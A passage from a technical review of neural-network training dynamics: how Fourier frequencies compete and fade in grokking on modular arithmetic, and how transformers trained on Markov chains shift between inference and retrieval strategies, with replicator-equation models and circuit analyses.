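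He et al. trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with strong weight decay. When memorisation ended, each neuron had a leading frequency and noisy contributions from others. The leading frequency then kept growing while the others shrank, which they attribute to weight decay, and test loss dropped sharply. The losing frequencies were therefore outgrown during memorisation but faded only afterwards.

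Adding decay to the growth equation shows that this fading need not involve a rival. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived separate equations for each frequency in a similar network, again for small weights. In the simplest case they become

dx/dt = C·x² − λx,

where C is a constant and λ is the decay. A frequency grows if it starts above λ/C and dies if it starts below. With C = 1 and λ = 0.9, a start of 1 leads to growth and a start of 0.8 to extinction, even though neither affects the other. Raising λ raises the threshold, which would reduce the number of survivors much as in the sweep by Ding and colleagues.

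Wang and colleagues also varied the weight decay in networks trained with 10% random labels. Without decay, the networks fitted every training example but had zero test accuracy. With a decay of 10⁻⁴, they learned the rule but also memorised the random labels. With 5 × 10⁻⁴ they learned only the rule, and with 10⁻³ training did not converge.

In the shared-embedding experiments, a circle's survival depends not only on the threshold but also on how well the other circles already solve the task. The threshold alone predicts that a circle starting at zero stays there whatever the others do, so it can't explain the revived circles.

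### When the remaining error favours missing frequencies

The loss function determines whether frequencies compete for the remaining error. Squared error trains the network to reproduce a target exactly. When the target is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, it contains every frequency equally, and learning one frequency does not reduce the error in another. In the model with partly overlapping pathways, this corresponds to c = 0, where the pathways are independent.

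*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses this case for a two-layer network, where groups of neurons learn one frequency after another, starting with the strongest in the input code, and the network retains the earlier ones. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) proved, also for squared error, that after the hidden layer has learned some of the frequencies, the gradient directs neurons only towards the missing ones. The remaining error then leads the network to learn a wider range of frequencies, instead of a few leading ones excluding the rest.

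Cross-entropy requires only that the correct logit be far enough ahead. Three strong circles can do this, and the gradient on every other circle then almost vanishes. Results from Mehendale and Chopra fit this explanation. Their MLPs needed 127 of 128 first-layer directions to keep the outputs within 10% when trained with squared error, but only about 70 to 81 when trained with cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy isn't enough to leave only a few frequencies, though. When He and colleagues trained 512 neurons with cross-entropy on all pairs modulo 23, competition left each neuron with one frequency, but all eleven remained across the network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern, with nearly equal numbers of neurons for each frequency.

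Transformers concentrate on fewer frequencies than MLPs do. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer, compared with about 75% in two MLPs. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) likewise describes an MLP that learned all frequencies and a transformer that learned only a few, with the selection depending on the random seed. This may be because many neurons can use the same circle in a shared embedding, so strengthening an existing circle takes less weight norm than building a new one. The networks differed in several ways, however, so these comparisons do not isolate that effect.

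### Equalising the gradients

The clearest intervention concerns neurons rather than frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained MLPs with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. When the network had just fitted its training data, the outgoing weights were spread almost perfectly evenly over these neurons. By the time it generalised, the weights were as concentrated as if only about 154 neurons had been in use.

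Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients for each neuron's incoming weights to the same size, without changing their direction. The effective number of neurons rose to 254. The network still used the Fourier rule and had almost the same training loss, although test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Rescaling the gradients after grokking also spread the weights out again, so the concentration was not permanent. The task did not require a few neurons to dominate. Neurons with small gradients had lost their outgoing weights because weight decay outweighed what they gained from training.

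The same method could test competition between circles by equalising the gradients across the 29 frequencies of a shared embedding while keeping weight decay at 0.5. If many more circles survived, unequal gradients would explain most of the disappearances. If only three to five still survived, the cause would have to be something else, such as how the MLP uses the circles.

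## Competition for a share of the prediction in Markov-chain tasks

A transformer that predicts a sequence gives each possible next item a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. If the prediction is a weighted average of several strategies' predictions, the weights must sum to one, so one strategy can gain weight only when another loses it. In transformers trained on Markov chains, a strategy can dominate early in training and later lose nearly all its weight. But the circuit behind a strategy can lose its share of the output without getting weaker, so the weights alone cannot show that it was suppressed.

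### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A transition matrix lists these probabilities. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, drew between 4 and 2,048 random matrices for chains with ten states and kept them fixed during training. For each training sequence, they picked one chain and generated 512 states from it. A two-layer transformer had to predict every next state without a label identifying the chain.

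Four strategies account for most of what the network does:

| Strategy | What it counts in the context | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency inference | How often each state occurs | Uses the frequencies directly |
| Transition inference | How often each state follows another | Estimates the transition probabilities |
| Frequency retrieval | How often each state occurs | Recognises a training chain and uses its stored matrix |
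| Transition retrieval | How often each state follows another | Recognises a training chain and uses its stored matrix |

Transition inference estimates the probability that state j follows state i as (1 + n_ij)/(10 + n_i), where n_i is the number of earlier occurrences of i with a known successor and n_ij is the number of those followed by j. If state 3 has occurred 40 times and state 7 followed it 20 times, the estimate is 21/50, or 42%. This method works equally well for chains the network has never seen. Transition retrieval averages the predictions of all the training chains, weighting each chain by the probability that it would have produced the context.

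Retrieval has the long-run advantage on the training data because recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating a whole matrix. Gibson and colleagues, who used a very similar task, calculated how ideal versions of the strategies would perform with 128 chains. Transition retrieval came close to its best performance after about 100 states of context, but transition inference needed about 10,000 states to become comparable, far more than the 256 in their training sequences.

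With 64 chains, Park and colleagues' network first used frequency inference, then transition inference. After about 1,000 training steps, it began to drift towards transition retrieval. Its error on training chains kept falling, while its error on new chains fell and then rose again. Its accuracy on the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2 reached 100% under transition inference but dropped to a third under retrieval, because the network followed the most similar training chain.

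### Shares and the replicator equation

With two strategies a and b, the weighted average is

π = ϑ·π_a + (1 − ϑ)·π_b,

where π_a and π_b are the probabilities that the strategies give to the next state, and ϑ is the share of strategy a. Park and colleagues fitted an average of all four strategies to copies of the network saved during training. The fit was almost perfect. They had used only sequences from training chains, yet the fitted weights also predicted how the error on new chains would change, which is good evidence that the four strategies describe the network's behaviour well.

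Bayes' rule gives a simple model of how such shares could change. Suppose an ideal observer does not know which of two fixed predictors is right and assigns probability ϑ to a. Each new example multiplies the odds, ϑ/(1 − ϑ), by the ratio of the probabilities that a and b gave to that example. If ℓ_a and ℓ_b are the average losses per example, the logarithm of the odds changes on average by ℓ_b − ℓ_a. Treating the number of examples n as continuous,

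d/dn log[ϑ/(1 − ϑ)] = ℓ_b − ℓ_a.

The left side equals (dϑ/dn)/[ϑ(1 − ϑ)], so

dϑ/dn = ϑ(1 − ϑ)(ℓ_b − ℓ_a).

The predictor with the lower loss gains a larger share of the prediction, and its share grows fastest when the shares are equal. If the difference in loss is 0.01, its share takes about 920 examples to rise from 1% to 99%.

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄), where x_i is the share of type i in a population, f_i is its fitness and f̄ is the average fitness. Here, fitness is the negative of the loss. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) derives the correspondence between Bayesian updating and this equation, and notes that Bayesian updating is an especially simple case because the fitness of a hypothesis does not depend on how common it is. This simplification fails in a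 network because the strategies are still learning and their shares affect how fast they learn.

The replicator equation is closely related to the Lotka–Volterra equations. When fitness depends linearly on the shares, a replicator system with n types is equivalent to a Lotka–Volterra system with n − 1 species. Another connection matters more for fading. Let A and B be the absolute strengths of two circuits, with

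dA/dt = A[r_a − c(A + B)]

dB/dt = B[r_b − c(A + B)].

If c is positive, these are the competition equations with both interaction coefficients equal to 1. If c is zero, the circuits do not interact at all. In both cases the share ϑ = A/(A + B) follows

dϑ/dt = ϑ(1 − ϑ)(r_a − r_b).

The competition term c cancels. The table below compares two pairs of circuits that start with A = 99 and B = 1. The first pair has r_a = 0, r_b = 0.1 and c = 0, and the second has r_a = 1, r_b = 1.1 and c = 0.01.

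| Time | Share of a in both pairs | Strength of a without competition | Strength of a with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| 46 | 50% | 99 | 52 |
| 92 | 1% | 99 | 1 |

The shares follow the same curve in both pairs, although circuit a is merely outgrown in one and suppressed in the other. Measuring the shares perfectly throughout training would therefore not distinguish the two cases.

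### Loss against complexity

An ideal Bayesian observer would also shift from one solution to another far faster than a transformer does. Each training step in the experiments by Park and colleagues contained 128 sequences, or about 65,000 predictions. If retrieval's loss were only 0.01 lower per prediction than transition inference's, a single step would shift the log odds by about 650 in retrieval's favor, and transition inference would never dominate.

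*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* adds two assumptions to account for this: networks learn less and less from each further training step, and they start out with a preference for simple solutions. After N steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising over generalising are

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − C.

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the network uses the evidence. C is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising. It equals log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The paper estimates both complexities by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. A memorising predictor must store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

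If p is the share of the memorising predictor, differentiating the formula gives

dp/dN = p(1 − p)(1 − α)·γ·N^(−α)·ΔL,

which is the replicator equation with a rate that declines during training. The complexity penalty determines the starting share and has no further effect. Weight decay works differently, because it keeps pulling on the weights and can decide which circuit survives. In this account, the predictor with the lower training loss always wins eventually. The two predictors have equal shares at

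N* = [C/(γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty makes the takeover happen four times as late.

The formula has three free parameters, α, β and γ. The paper tests it on linear regression, a classification task and a simplified version of the Markov task in which only frequencies matter. One set of three values had to fit 11 training runs at many points during training, and also had to predict conditions left out of the fit. Across 72 combinations of task, network size and other settings, the formula's average fit to the network's predictions was 97% of variance explained for regression, 92% agreement for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the frequency task. The method of Park and colleagues would need more than 900 separately fitted weights for many of these combinations.

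The trade-off predicts behaviour very well, but it does not identify a mechanism. The formula uses no measurements of the network's weights, and the paper explicitly leaves open how training carries out the trade-off. The fit would be just as good if the generalising circuit stayed intact and lost only its share of the prediction. The complexity penalty also depends partly on the network. The fitted value of β falls as the MLP layers get wider, and the size of a compressed program need not match what a transformer has to learn. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training brought the networks closer to the formula, although the effect wore off later. An ideal Bayesian observer has no learning rate, so any mechanism must involve details of gradient descent that the formula leaves out.

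### What training does to the losing circuit

Gibson and colleagues use the weighted average as an intuitive model of training, in which the network learns the share ϑ as well as the two circuits. Let π_a, π_b and π now be the probabilities given to the correct next state, so that the loss is −log π. Gradient descent then changes ϑ in proportion to (π_a − π_b)/π, so the circuit that currently predicts better gains share.

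Training also pushes π_a upwards with strength ϑ/π. If circuit a has a share of 1% and gives the correct state a probability of 0.2, while b gives it 0.4, this push is about 200 times weaker than it would be if a were alone. This can block a circuit that has not yet formed, even if it would have become the better one. But the push on π_a never becomes negative, so this model does not explain why a finished circuit would get worse.

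Weight decay could shrink a circuit that training no longer maintains, but only slowly at the settings Gibson and colleagues used. Decay multiplied each weight by 0.999999 per step, so an unused weight would lose about 63% of its size over a run of a million steps. A faster decline would suggest that the circuits share some component that has to do different things for each.

### The inference circuit loses its second attention layer

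Gibson and colleagues identified a small circuit of components for each of the four strategies. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

For frequency inference, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence and the first MLP layer turns this average into a prediction. Frequency retrieval uses the same average, but both MLP layers combine it with the current state to look up stored probabilities.

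Both transition strategies need the first attention layer to attend to the previous state, but they use the second attention layer differently. In transition inference, the second layer acts as an induction head, averaging the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In transition retrieval, the first MLP layer converts each pair of neighbouring states into a code, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence. This average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, identifies the chain. The second MLP layer then uses the vector and the current state to produce the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was processing chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

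The second attention layer therefore has to focus on a few positions for transition inference and spread its attention widely for retrieval. Gibson and colleagues measured its attention to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This attention was high only while transition inference dominated. Park and colleagues saw the same change in a network with one attention head per layer and 64 training chains. The second layer's attention was focused during transition inference and almost uniform again after retrieval took over.

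This is good evidence of suppression, because the inference circuit lost a step it cannot work without. In a comparison with more chains (2,048), retrieval did not noticeably appear during the 108,000 training steps and transition inference lasted until the end, which supports the idea that retrieval caused the loss. The suppression was partial, though, because the first layer kept attending to the previous state, which retrieval also requires. Frequency inference has a similar loss earlier in training, when the first layer stops averaging over the sequence.

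Some results do not fit a simple competition for attention. Networks with 16 heads switched between strategies under much the same conditions as networks with one head, although extra heads should have made it easier to keep both circuits. Park and colleagues suggest that one head might support several strategies by using different parts of the residual stream. They leave open whether the inference circuit can survive unused after retrieval takes over.

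Gibson and colleagues also forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly throughout training. All four strategies still appeared, as long as the residual stream had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold every transition probability in a ten-by-ten matrix. A task vector of that size can support both inference and retrieval. In the standard network, inference fades through the loss of the focused attention pattern, but a network can evidently have both abilities without any conflict over that pattern.

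The description of the retrieval circuit is also less complete where fading occurs. A small circuit reproduced the network's behaviour well with 32 chains, but with 64 or 128 chains the circuit needed many more connections. The task-vector experiment still worked in those networks. One could test directly whether the inference circuit survives by inserting the earlier attention pattern into a network that has switched to retrieval and checking whether the network can predict new chains again.

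### Below about 94 chains, transition inference is blocked

The number of training chains determines whether transition inference forms at all and whether it lasts:

| Number of chains | Order in which the strategies dominate | Transition inference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Frequency inference, frequency retrieval, transition retrieval | Blocked |
| About 94 to several thousand | Frequency inference, transition inference, transition retrieval | Forms, then fades |
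| More than several thousand (extrapolated) | Frequency inference, transition inference | Stays |

The lower threshold is sharp. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed the inference circuit early, others still lacked it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. As in the one-layer transformer, once one circuit has reduced the loss, little training signal remains for the other.

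Adding more chains slows memorisation but does not affect how long the inference circuit takes to form. Gibson and colleagues studied this formation time in a simplified transformer. While the network still predicts from frequencies, small statistical regularities start to shift its attention in the right direction. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity from the data, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time rather than linearly, as their theory predicted. In the simplified transformer, the formation time grows roughly as N/log N, where N is now the sequence length, so doubling the length from 256 to 512 states multiplies the formation time by about 1.8.

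If this threshold depends on which circuit forms first, changing the speed of either circuit should move it. Gibson and colleagues tested this in the two speed experiments mentioned earlier. When they slowed transition inference by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP layer the chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. They checked that each change had little effect on the speed of the other circuit.

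The experiment with the slower gradient is a cleaner test than the one that supplies the chain's identity. Transition retrieval also needs attention to the previous state, but the competing solution at this threshold is frequency retrieval, which does not. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up memorisation, but it also lets the network reach a lower loss because it no longer has to recognise the chain from the context. This advantage may account for some of the tenfold rise. Both experiments are strong evidence about blocking because they measured whether the inference circuit ever formed, but they do not show why the circuit fades in networks where it has already formed.

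Park and colleagues found other changes that favour one strategy by making it easier to learn. When each input token also contained the latest transition, the network could count transitions without first building an attention head for them, and the frequency retrieval stage disappeared. Among networks trained with the same amount of computation, making the residual stream four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for transition inference from 64 to 1,024. They attribute this to faster memorisation, since a wider network should still be able to perform inference. Larger networks seemed to be better at inference when compared after the same number of training steps, so the apparent effect of size depends on whether the runs are matched by computation or by steps.

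### Is the upper threshold a limit on capacity?

Above 94 chains, memorisation eventually replaces transition inference, but this takes longer as the number of chains, K, grows. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the formation of the inference circuit until the training loss fell below that of ideal transition inference, which is possible only with some memorisation. This time grew approximately as 1/(7,000 − K)². According to this formula, the replacement takes four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 144 times as long with 6,500, and it should never happen above about 7,000.

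They also counted the chains on which a network did better than ideal transition inference. The proportion fell steadily beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations. Near the threshold the loss keeps falling slowly, so it is hard to tell whether a network will never memorise or just needs more training.

An ideal memorising predictor has a lower training loss than transition inference at every number of chains considered. If there is a real upper threshold, it must come from a limit on what the network can store or use. Gibson and colleagues looked for this limit in their reduced model of the retrieval circuit, which has no competing inference circuit. Adding a second hidden layer to the part that turns task vectors into predictions raised the threshold from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. Adding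 a layer to the part that builds the task vector had little effect. The bottleneck seems to be turning a chain's identity into the right probabilities, rather than recognising the chain.

Capacity is the most likely explanation, but the experiment does not fully separate it from learning speed. An extra layer can also change how quickly a network learns, and the runs stopped after 400,000 steps. The same ambiguity affects a result from Park and colleagues, who changed the width of the MLPs' hidden layers. Transition inference appeared with only 32 chains when the layers were one-sixteenth of their usual width, and no longer appeared with 64 when they were four times that usual width. Narrower layers can store less, but they may also memorise more slowly.

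*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives a reason to doubt that the threshold is absolute. In its experiments, networks kept moving slowly towards memorisation even with many training tasks. Its formula predicts that memorisation will eventually take over whenever it gives a lower loss, although the wait grows faster than the number of tasks and becomes infinite if the two predictors give the same answers. A very long wait and a true limit look much the same in a finite run. The control suggested for the twelve-layer network, which adds room without speeding up memorisation, would also help here if applied to the second MLP layer with more than 7,000 chains.
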